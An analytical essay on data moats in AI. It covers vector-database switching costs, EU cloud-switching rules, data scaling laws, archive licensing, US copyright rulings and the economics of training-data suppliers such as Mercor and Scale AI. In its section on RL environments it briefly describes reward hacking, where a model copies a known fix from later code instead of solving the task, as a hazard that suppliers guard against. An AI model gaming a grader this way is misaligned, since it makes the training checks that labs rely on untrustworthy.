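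Leaving a vector database is also cheap. Suppose a company has 100 million passages and each vector contains 1,536 numbers of four bytes. The vectors take up about 614 gigabytes, which would cost $55 to transfer at $0.09 per gigabyte. Making new vectors from the company's documents instead would cost $1,000, at 500 tokens per passage and OpenAI's 2024 price of two cents per million tokens for its small embedding model. Engineers would still have to change and test the application, but an application usually calls the vector database in only a few places.

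Performance didn't protect the specialists for long either. In 2024 Timescale compared Pinecone's storage-optimized index with PostgreSQL running pgvector and Timescale's own extension. On 50 million vectors, PostgreSQL handled 16 times as many queries a second at the same accuracy. Timescale sells PostgreSQL services and chose the test, so the real gap may be smaller. But even equal performance would have removed most customers' reason to pay for a second database.

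General databases haven't taken over the whole vector search market. Turbopuffer, a newer specialist, keeps most vectors in cheap cloud storage and loads only the ones in use. It reports that the coding assistant Cursor cut its costs by 95% by switching to it. Companies with billions of vectors can save enough to justify a separate system, but most others can probably use the database they already have. Cursor's move also shows that a specialist's biggest customers can leave for another specialist.

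Snowflake and Databricks benefit when customers don't want to move their data or manage another system. Both now sell PostgreSQL databases, and 金融界 reports that a software company chose Snowflake over a specialized real-time database for those reasons. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google can benefit from the same reluctance, since they sell competing data warehouses to customers who already store their files with them.

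### Rules on switching

From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud providers from charging customers for the process of switching. The ban includes egress fees for data that a customer moves to another provider or to its own servers (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Until then, providers can charge no more than the switch costs them, according to the law firm RPC. The Act covers software sold as a cloud service as well as rented servers, so it also applies to data platforms.

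In the example, the ban would save the company at most $90,000 of its $8.1 million. The old provider has to supply information, support and tools, but Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that it doesn't have to rebuild the service on the new provider's systems. The customer still pays to rewrite its queries and run both platforms. A company that keeps using two clouds can still be charged for transfers, but the Act limits these charges to the provider's costs. The Dutch competition regulator published 52 pages of draft guidance on the rules in October (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*).

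Providers may also charge a penalty for ending a fixed contract early. DLA Piper (2025) says they must disclose it before the customer signs. RPC adds that the penalty must be proportionate but that the Act doesn't define "proportionate". If the company in the example had two years left on its contract and owed half of the remaining payments, it would pay $4 million, more than forty times the transfer fee.

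The European Commission has proposed exempting some custom-made services and smaller providers from switching duties under older contracts, though the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the ban on switching charges would still apply. Lawmakers were still negotiating the proposal in the summer of 2026.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in the final decision of its cloud market investigation, in July 2025, that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider each year. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. The CMA concluded that egress fees and technical barriers both harmed competition. The decision didn't ban the fees, but recommended that the CMA consider using its newer digital-markets powers against the two companies.

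A low switching rate alone doesn't prove that customers feel trapped, since satisfied customers stay too. It also leaves out customers who keep their old systems in place and put new work with a second provider. Luke Hogg and Sophia Bulla of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, doubt that fees explain much of the low rate. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (2026), they call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address the hyperscalers' product bundles instead. The CMA, however, did not find that one kind of bundling, discounts for committed spending, harmed competition.

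The invented company's costs support Hogg and Bulla's view of fees, at least for a complete move. The company would need about eight years to recover the cost of leaving, and abolishing the transfer fee would shorten that by about a month.

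## How far a stock of data keeps rivals out

A data inventory is a stock of data that a firm owns or controls, such as a newspaper's archive or a hospital group's X-rays. Larry Ellison's prediction that private data will keep its value is about the owners of such data, not the platforms that store it.

A stock of data keeps rivals out only if it improves something customers pay for, rivals can't get a substitute, and the owner can keep it exclusive. Experian, a credit bureau, meets all three conditions fairly well. Banks pay to know whether a loan applicant has missed payments, public text doesn't contain this information, and lenders share their records only with companies they trust. But most big American lenders also report to Equifax and TransUnion, so Experian's records keep out startups much better than they keep out these two old competitors.

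MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, a 2026 investor newsletter, similarly argues that data is the most likely source of lasting differences between model labs, because rich rivals can get similar computing power and hire similar people. It quotes James Betker, an OpenAI engineer, who observed in 2023 that large models trained on the same data for long enough end up nearly the same. If he is right, a lab with unique data will have a unique model, but only as long as rivals can't get the same data.

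### Diminishing returns

Researchers measure a language model by its loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model is big enough, its loss depends on the amount of training data roughly as

L(D) = E + B/D^β.

D is the number of tokens in the training data, and L(D) is the resulting loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, where B scales this term and β determines how quickly it shrinks as the data grows.

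With β = 0.3, doubling the data cuts the data-limited part by about 19% (2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81). Ten times as much data halves it, and halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount.

The effect on the total loss is smaller. In its 2022 study of the Chinchilla model, Google DeepMind estimated E at 1.69, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. With a trillion tokens, the data-limited part is about 0.18, so the loss of a very large model would be 1.87. With ten trillion tokens, the loss would be 1.78, which is less than 5% lower. A small drop in loss can still produce noticeably better answers, but a rival with a tenth of the data would not be far behind.

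A lead in data also becomes less useful as everyone collects more. Suppose the leader always has ten times as much data as its rival. With β = 0.3, the gap between their losses halves whenever both multiply their data by ten.

Researchers disagree about β. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) argues that patterns in language determine it. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reply that the value this theory predicts fits only the early part of training. They argue that β is later about one-third for almost any data, because of how models turn scores into probabilities. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got lower values for models that go over a small dataset many times. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, got a higher one for small models trained on web text.

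| Estimate | β | Removed by doubling the data | Removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory based on language statistics | 0.14–0.19 | 9–12% | 28–35% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.23–0.24 | 15% | 41–42% |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.28 | 18% | 48% |
| Liu and Gore's theory | 0.33 | 21% | 54% |
| Chinchilla, replication | 0.37 | 23% | 57% |
| Subramanyam and colleagues | 0.40 | 24% | 60% |

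The percentages refer only to the data-limited part of the loss. Returns diminish in every row.

Better data might be harder for rivals to match than more data. Liu and Gore think that the details of a dataset change B but not β, which would make good data worth the same multiple of ordinary data at any size. If β is one-third, lowering B by 20% would help about as much as doubling the amount of data.

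Models tolerate a fair amount of bad data. Subramanyam and colleagues replaced half the tokens in some training documents with random ones. Their results imply that damaging a tenth of the documents this way does about as much harm as removing a tenth of the data, which raises the part of the model's loss that comes from limited data by only about 4%.

With enough computing power, filtering the training data can make a model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of it. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the raw text if they trained for long enough, and some even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. The paper estimates that, for a 240-trillion-token web collection,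 raw text would beat a standard filter at about 10^30 operations, far more than any known training run has used. Skill at filtering is therefore still valuable to labs, but it may become less so as computing gets cheaper.

Larger models may make unique data more valuable. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same text and found that having less text hurt larger models more. The formula above leaves this out, so it probably understates how much a small dataset would hold back a lab that trains very large models. But these experiments used at most 400 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what labs use.

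### From a support chatbot to a law library

*The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019), by Martin Casado and Peter Lauten of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known case against data moats from before the current AI boom. It argues that most supposed data network effects are only scale effects, and that these weaken as a company grows. New data costs more to find because the company already has the common cases, and it is worth less because it applies to fewer customers.

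One example is a chatbot that answered customer support questions. The company could easily collect examples of simple questions, such as "Where is my package?", but customers asked many others only once. After the first 20% of the effort, the chatbot covered about 20% of queries. Coverage then levelled off at about 40%, and more data no longer helped. A competitor could catch up with the leader by reaching the same limit.

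The 40% limit probably had more to do with the chatbot than with customer support. Modern language models can recognize an oddly worded question about a late package without having seen it before. A rival can start with one of these general models, which makes the old company's collection of questions even less valuable. The rival still needs access to delivery records, but those belong to the store.

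Six years later, two other partners at the same firm recommended in *Fruits of the Walled Garden* that startups build closed collections of data (Andrusko and Rampell, 2025). They gave two examples. VLex, founded in Spain in 2000, spent decades acquiring, licensing and digitizing court decisions and laws scattered across regional jurisdictions. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions, licensed medical research that general models often can't read because it is behind paywalls.

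The two articles are about different uses of data. The chatbot learned from examples, and one more example of a common question barely improved it. VLex and OpenEvidence also look up documents when a user asks a question, so even the ten-millionth document in the collection can be essential, since a lawyer who misses one important judgment can lose a case.

For this kind of use, the last few documents can be the most valuable. Suppose a legal brief depends on ten earlier judgments, and the gaps in a collection are random. A collection with 95% of all judgments contains all ten needed judgments about 60% of the time, and one with 99% contains them about 90% of the time. Going from 95% to 99% takes 4% more documents. In the scaling formula with β = 0.3, 4% more training data would remove only about 1% of the data-limited loss.

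Casado and Lauten had already made an exception for collections like these. They named Equifax, Experian and the legal publisher LexisNexis as companies whose data had protected them for decades, and thought such data was most defensible when there were few sources or the sources would deal with only one vendor. Andrusko and Rampell present owning such data as a strategy. They have a business reason to be optimistic, since their article ends by inviting founders of such companies to get in touch.

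The data in their two examples is less exclusive than they suggest. Spain's judiciary publishes many judgments online, and the legal publisher Aranzadi has a large collection of its own. Medical publishers can license their journals to OpenEvidence's rivals unless a contract forbids it, and one of the largest, Elsevier, sells its own AI assistant for doctors. Clio, which makes software for law firms, still agreed to buy vLex for $1 billion in 2025, though that price also covered vLex's software and customers.

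### How rivals get around a closed collection

A company that can't get real data can make synthetic data. Casado and Lauten describe a startup that used synthetic data and a handful of engineers to beat two large companies with decades of records. Language model developers usually make synthetic data by having an existing model rewrite real text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, a small open model rephrased some web pages and wrote textbook passages starting from others. Rewriting can help a new model learn more from facts its developer already has, but it can't supply a court decision the developer has never seen.

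A rival can also train on the answers of a competitor's model without seeing the data behind them. In 2023 Stanford researchers paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples and used them to turn Meta's Llama into a passable assistant called Alpaca. At $15 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., later in 2023) found that such copies picked up the original's style much better than its factual knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

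Rivals can use a model's answers to copy its general skills more easily than to copy a law library it draws on. Each answer reveals only a few passages, so a rival would need to ask an enormous number of questions to reconstruct the library, and the owner could notice and block the rival. Most labs' terms also forbid using their models' answers to train competing models, though this is hard to enforce against a company in another country.

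Rivals often find it simpler to buy similar data. A hospital group with ten million X-rays can't keep rivals out if another group will sell them a million, because diminishing returns make the smaller set nearly as useful for training. Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by MBI Deep Dives, estimates that AI companies spend about $7 billion a year with data vendors and expects this to grow more than tenfold by 2030. Some of these vendors produce new data to order.

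Rivals can also get more out of the data they have, most simply by training on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text. After that, the gains quickly diminished.

Kim and colleagues found a way to train much better models on a fixed dataset of 200 million tokens. They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that discourages a model from memorizing its training text, to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited computing power, this method would need 5.17 times less data than ordinary training to reach the same loss. The best group of models they actually trained gave a gain equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

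The result was similar with specialized data. After further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, eight copies of a small Llama model together averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model given ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. Running eight models costs about eight times as much as running one, but in the earlier experiment a single small model trained on the group's output kept 83% of the group's improvement. A company can therefore make up for some missing data with computing power, which Google can afford more easily than a startup.

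### When data efficiency helps the data-rich

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) shows that learning from fewer examples can hurt companies with a lot of data but also helps them. The access effect is that companies with less data can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, gets better results from the data they already have.

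Kim and colleagues found about the same β for ordinary training and for their improved methods, which suggests that the improvement should act like multiplying everyone's data by the same number. If a leader and its rival both got the equivalent of 5.17 times as much data, the leader would stay ahead, but its lead in loss would shrink by about a third.

A lead in performance can be worth more money even after it shrinks. Tucker and colleagues point out that raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999. Suppose a data-rich company's document checker makes mistakes on 1% of documents and its rival's on 2%, and a better training method halves both rates. The company's lead in accuracy falls from 1 percentage point to half a point, but its lead in the expected number of documents checked before the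 first mistake grows from 50 to 100.

| | Data-rich company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before | 1% | 2% |
| Documents before the first error | 99 | 49 |
| Error rate after | 0.5% | 1% |
| Documents before the first error | 199 | 99 |

Suppose a better method halves error rates, from 1% to 0.5% for the data-rich company and from 2% to 1% for its rival. The gap in error rates falls from 1 percentage point to half a point, but the gap in the average number of documents checked before an error doubles, from 50 to 100. If customers will only buy a checker that averages at least 150 documents before an error, neither company could sell to them before, and now only the data-rich company can. If customers need only 90, the data-rich company could already sell to them, and now the rival can too.

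Large companies may also earn more from the same improvement. A 5% increase in the time people spend on a service is worth much more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million. This advantage comes from the users, who are a complementary asset, so the larger company would have it even if its rivals had the same data.

### What archives sell for

Licensing deals give some idea of what labs think data is worth. The prices below come from press reports, except the last, which is roughly a legal settlement divided by the number of books it covers.

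| Archive | Paid by | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp newspapers | OpenAI | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit posts | Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times articles | Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins books | Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | Anthropic | Agreed 2025, approved 2026 | About $3,000 per book |

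These sums are useful to the owners but small compared with their other income. News Corp's deal is worth roughly 0.5% of its annual revenue, the New York Times' about 1%, and Reddit's nearly 5% of its 2024 revenue. The prices may understate what the archives contribute to a model, because labs had already trained on much of this material without paying. A lab may therefore be paying partly to avoid a lawsuit and partly to get new articles and posts, since old ones go out of date.

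A data license also doesn't keep rivals out if the owner can sell them the same data. Reddit signed a deal with OpenAI three months after its deal with Google. If five labs would each pay $60 million a year for an archive, a lab that wanted exclusive access would have to offer more than $300 million a year. Because additional data brings diminishing returns, few archives would improve a general model enough to justify that price. An exclusive license makes more sense for a company like OpenEvidence, whose customers need particular documents.

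### What the courts have allowed

An archive's owner can charge much more if labs need its permission. In the United States, whether they need it depends mostly on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. In November 2026, Williams reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

In the best-known ruling, from June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, and the settlement was approved in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). That is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, whereas a startup that had done the same thing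 would probably have gone bankrupt.

Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut them up and scan them. If other courts agree, a lab can get most books for the price of a used copy, perhaps $10, instead of paying $5,000 for a license. A publisher could then charge extra only for convenience or for material that isn't on sale. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that this ruling and one in favor of Meta the same month each depended on the evidence in its own case.

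Data owners do better against direct competitors. Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup, trained its software on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. According to Law360, Ross said it had used only about 25,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. That is less than 0.1% of them, so a rival may need very little of a large collection. But Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit, so legal action protected the data better than the size of the collection did.

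In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the company's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly by using them for a very similar purpose. Mills reads the decision as rejecting fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading would help almost every archive owner, but it goes well beyond the judge's own summary of the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

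The same court was more lenient when the copied material was the law itself. In April 2026 it found that UpCodes, a building-code search website, was probably allowed to republish private technical standards that governments had made part of the law, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. A legal publisher in the United States therefore has a stronger claim to its own summaries than to the laws and judgments it collects. VLex has more protection in the European Union, where a separate database right lasts 15 years and covers large investments in collecting material, even if the material is public.

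The next important decision will probably come in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that supports fair use, calls them the latest and most important opportunity to settle the question. If labs have to license their training data, archive owners will be able to charge more, but the cost will also protect the largest labs from new competitors. A $1 billion annual bill would take about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but all the revenue of a lab with $1 billion in sales.

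## Suppliers of training data

Much of what labs want their models to learn isn't in any archive. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives the example of a merger agreement. Anyone can read the published contract, but it doesn't show how the bankers checked the accounts, dealt with odd figures and revised their forecasts. Labs pay companies such as Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI and Handshake to produce this kind of data, and those companies hire professionals by the hour. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October.

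Sales are growing very fast. But suppliers pay most of the money to contractors, and some newcomers have gone from almost nothing to large sales in about a year.

### What labs buy

The simplest product is a label, such as an outline around each cyclist in a photograph. For language models, the label is often a preference. For example, a doctor ranks several diagnoses of the same case. The lab trains a second model to predict such rankings, then uses that model to score the main model's answers.

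Some suppliers also sell complete answers written by experts for a model to imitate. Others write rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain. Mercor's first benchmark averaged 29 criteria per task, according to Contrary Research. Another model can grade answers against a rubric, so the lab doesn't need an expert, such as a lawyer, to read every one.

Records of real work, such as code changes, support tickets and screen recordings, show the decisions people made while doing the work. Sean Cai, who helps companies sell such records to labs, thinks they become more valuable as models improve. He argues in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that examples made up by hired experts are good for teaching a weak model the basics, but that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could already solve most made-up coding tasks at the first attempt.

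The newest product is the RL environment, software that gives a model practice tasks and grades its attempts automatically. Most large suppliers now sell these environments as well as data.

| Company | Original business | Latest reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Recruiting engineers | $3 billion annualized, October 2026 |
| Surge AI | Labeling | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Scale AI | Labeling | Just under $1 billion in 2025 |
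| Handshake | Job site for students | Nearly $1 billion annualized from AI training, 2026 |
| Turing | Recruiting software developers | About $300 million annualized, early 2025 |
| Micro1 | Recruiting with an AI interviewer | Over $100 million annualized, December 2025 |

Mercor's revenue figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Mercor*. Surge's comes from *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), and Scale gave its own to Forbes. Contrary Research lists both the Surge and Scale figures. Mercor and Handshake report gross revenue, which includes the money they pay to contractors.

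Four of the six suppliers began by matching people with jobs. Mercor once recruited more than a thousand engineers for labs through Scale. 周 reports that when some of the engineers complained about how Scale paid and managed them, Mercor started selling to the labs directly.

### From a software fault to a sale

In March 2026, Mercor and the coding company Cognition released a benchmark that includes tasks on finding faults in running software. To build each task, an engineer starts with a real problem and its fix, both recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub. The engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, then adds chat messages, a monitoring system and a reference fix. With some changes, labs can use the same material to train models to find such faults.

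In a debugging task, the model receives a short instruction, reads the logs, runs commands and edits the code. A grader then runs tests to check whether the fault is gone. No such test exists for a legal memo, so an expert writes a rubric and a language model uses it to grade the memo. Mercor has said that its AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on one benchmark.

Before the sale, a reviewer approves the task, sends it back or discards it. The supplier also has to check that the model can't get a high score without doing the work. In a task built from GitHub, for example, the model might look through later versions of the code and copy the actual fix. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and labs for Epoch AI, a research institute, and resistance to this kind of cheating was the quality they mentioned most consistently. One founder said it takes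 "many many iterations" to rule out such tricks.

The task also has to be the right difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each of n attempts, the chance of that happening is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate would fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time, and all 128 attempts 8% of the time. If the model never succeeds, the supplier can ask another expert to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible.

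Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, though a few complex programming tasks sell for as much as $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Contracts are often worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter.

Labs have a good reason to pay for quality, because a useless task also wastes the computing used to train on it, which the startup Mechanize estimates at around $2,400 per task. Suppose one supplier charges $500 per task and 40% of its tasks are useless, while another charges $1,500 and only 10% are useless. Including computing, each useful task costs the lab $4,833 from the first supplier and $4,333 from the second. A supplier with reliable quality control can therefore charge three times as much and still cost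 the lab less per useful task.

### Data made to order and data held in stock

When a lab orders data to its own specification, the supplier usually sells it once. A supplier can also produce a dataset at its own expense and sell copies to several labs, and Mercor now advertises such "off-the-shelf" data. The supplier then holds an inventory that loses value as the data goes out of date.

Training tasks lose value as models improve. A lab might discard a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. By the formula above, a task with a 98% success rate wastes as many training rounds as one with a 2% success rate. Some tasks gain value at first, because a task that no model can solve today becomes useful for training when the next model solves it occasionally.

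Suppose a dataset costs $1 million to make, and two new labs buy it every six months. The first two pay $400,000 each, and the price halves every six months.

| Half-year | Price per lab | Sales | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Second | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Third | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Fourth | $50,000 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |

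Total sales approach $800,000 ÷ (1 − ½) = $1.6 million. The supplier recovers its costs in the second half-year and ends up with a gross margin of 37.5%.

A lab that wants exclusive rights to the dataset has to pay at least what those sales would bring in, $1.6 million, which is four times the opening price. Interest and the cost of finding buyers would lower this a little. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as ordinary ones, so the invented numbers may be close to real ones. In general, if n labs buy in each period and the price keeps a fraction r of its value from one period to the next, an exclusive deal costs at least n/(1 − r) times the opening price, before those small reductions.

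The lab could halve its cost by asking for six months of exclusivity instead of permanent exclusivity. The supplier would give up $800,000 of sales in that time and could then sell to everyone else at the reduced price. The lab would still keep the data from its rivals while it was most useful. Cai says Anthropic is the lab best known for seeking exclusive deals when it finds a new kind of environment.

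The supplier's profit depends heavily on how many labs buy. With one buyer per half-year, sales would total $800,000 and the supplier would lose $200,000. With three, sales would total $2.4 million, for a gross margin of 58%. With two buyers but a price that fell by three-quarters every six months, sales would barely cover the cost.

Making datasets to order is much safer. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and at that margin a supplier that spends $1 million making a dataset to order charges about $1.49 million. In the example, the supplier that holds stock takes all the risk of finding buyers and earns only about $110,000 more. Holding stock becomes much more profitable with a third regular buyer, but few labs can spend this much on data, and those that lag behind often buy later at a lower price.

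### How much labs spend, and with whom

Cai, a trader, has estimated that each lab spends $10–15 billion a year on annotation, according to AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), an account of one of his talks. This looks much too high, because the six companies in the table above have combined revenue of about $6.8 billion from all their customers, though the figures come from different dates and some of the companies have grown since. Will DePue's estimate of about $7 billion a year for the whole industry is much closer to that total. Cai doesn't explain what his figure includes, so it may cover labs' own data teams.

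His account of how labs buy is more plausible. He says labs work with 20 to 30 suppliers each because they don't trust any one supplier to maintain quality as it grows, and he expects the industry to stay fragmented. Barber and Denain's interviewees also said the main bottleneck was growing without losing quality. A lab that divides its spending equally among 25 suppliers loses 4% of its supply if it drops one, while that supplier might lose a far larger share of its revenue. Mercor received 91% of its revenue from makers of AI models in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

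Labs still buy data even though they have enormous records of how people use their products. A chatbot conversation may show that a lawyer asked for a contract clause, but not how the lawyer later changed it or whether the client accepted it. Companies hold much of that evidence internally. Cai points to attempts to buy companies' Slack messages and their task records from Jira, a project-tracking program.

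Labs can also make data themselves, which keeps their plans private and means they don't pay a supplier's margin. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house. Outside suppliers keep an advantage when a lab suddenly needs many workers for a short time, such as a thousand accountants for two months, because the lab would otherwise have to recruit them and then let them go.

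### What happened to Scale AI

Scale AI, founded in 2016, was the best-known supplier of training data until 2025. It had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and supplied OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run AI at Meta.

OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale. Contrary Research attributes both decisions to concerns about neutrality, since Meta competes with them. That explanation is less certain for OpenAI, which said it had already been winding down the work, according to AllMind's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*. Reuters reported at the time that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, equal to nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue.

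Labs care about a supplier's neutrality because their orders reveal their plans. If a lab orders thousands of tasks about tax returns, it is probably working on a product for accountants. Cai says that Anthropic bought cybersecurity data in January 2026 and biology data in March and April, and that related products followed two to three months later. AI Engineer notes that the timing doesn't establish a connection, and that Anthropic had announced its life sciences work earlier. But if an outside trader thinks he can guess a lab's next product from its purchases, a competitor with access to the supplier's order book could learn a lot more.

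Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting power, but that didn't address the worry about Wang, who knew what Scale's customers had been buying and now worked for one of their rivals. His successor, Jason Droege, later told Forbes that the company had expected turbulence because "our founder went to another lab to help them".

A month after the deal, Scale cut 14% of its staff and stopped working with 500 contractors (OODAloop). Droege blamed overhiring in the labeling business and "shifts in market demand". Investors were unsure how to assess the company. Greg Martin, who arranges sales of shares in private companies, called the deal a "quasi-acquihire", meaning that Meta had made it mostly to hire Scale's people, and wondered whether Scale had already had its exit (Newsio (2025)).

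Yet Scale's revenue rose to just under $1 billion in 2025. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that this was the company's best year ever and that it signed more than half of the year's contracts in one quarter. Simplify's *Scale AI* cites a Forbes estimate that Meta has promised to buy enough each year until 2030 to make up nearly half of Scale's sales. Based on 2025 revenue, that leaves roughly $500 million from other customers. Sales to those customers have therefore fallen since 2024, unless Meta already accounted for more than 40% of the total that year.

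Scale has also moved into building AI applications for companies such as Ernst & Young and Cisco, and for the American military, which raised the spending limit on Scale's contract fivefold to $500 million in May 2026. In July the company hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) takes the appointment as a sign that Scale sees itself as a supplier of AI to businesses rather than a data company.

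Scale's competitors benefited at once. Mercor co-founder Adarsh Hiremath said it was rare for "your biggest competitor" to get "torpedoed overnight". Mercor's annualized revenue grew from about $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million in October, though demand for expert data was rising anyway.

A supplier's neutrality, meaning its independence from the big labs, isn't a moat in the usual sense, because any new company starts with it. A supplier can lose it in a day and can't charge much for it. When Scale's customers left, Surge, Mercor and Turing were all independent, so a lab could choose whichever was cheapest or best.

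A supplier can also lose customers' trust by accident. In the spring of 2026, hackers broke into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, widely used AI software, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta paused its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's annualized revenue still passed $2 billion in June, so other customers' growing orders more than made up for the loss. Mercor also wants to sell to Chinese model developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, and American labs may not like sharing a supplier with them.

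### Experts, quality records and live businesses

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, one of the investors, said the company had built "something hard to replicate" (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). If Mercor keeps a third of the $3 billion in annualized revenue that Sacra estimates, the valuation is about 20 times its annualized gross profit, so investors evidently expect it to be more than a staffing agency.

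Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. In a typical week in May, just over 30,000 of them were working, or about 0.6%. Mercor was paying them more than $14 million a week, or around $470 each. That is about five and a half hours of work at the $85 an hour Mercor reported as its average in October 2025. The work is a side job for most of them, and they can easily sign up with a competitor too.

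Handshake's growth is good evidence that experts are easy to recruit. The Information reports that its annualized revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. Handshake had a big advantage in its job site with 18 million students and graduates, but Micro1 had no such site and its revenue still grew from $7 million to $100 million in 2025. Capital doesn't seem to be a major obstacle either, since Surge had passed $1 billion in annual revenue and was reportedly profitable before it sought any outside investment (SiliconANGLE (2025)).

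Records of who does good work could be harder to copy. Contrary Research argues that Mercor learns from every project which experts are reliable and what each lab wants, so its matching improves and a newcomer can't easily catch up. This fits one founder's comment to Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is.

This argument has two problems. First, a lab with 25 suppliers gives each of them only part of the evidence about what it wants. Second, the most useful information, whether the data improved the model, comes from the lab's own training runs. Barber and Denain found that suppliers often don't know how labs use the data they buy. Unless labs share those results, a supplier learns only which work passed review.

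Cai also thinks suppliers' own measures of quality can mislead. He describes companies that collect questions a model gets wrong, publish them as a benchmark, and then sell data that raises scores on it. Mercor sells training data and also runs a set of benchmarks called APEX. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases came first on the corporate law part of one APEX benchmark. The model may have become better at legal work, but a test designed by someone other than Mercor would be more convincing. Cai has an interest in this dispute because he competes with large suppliers for labs' money.

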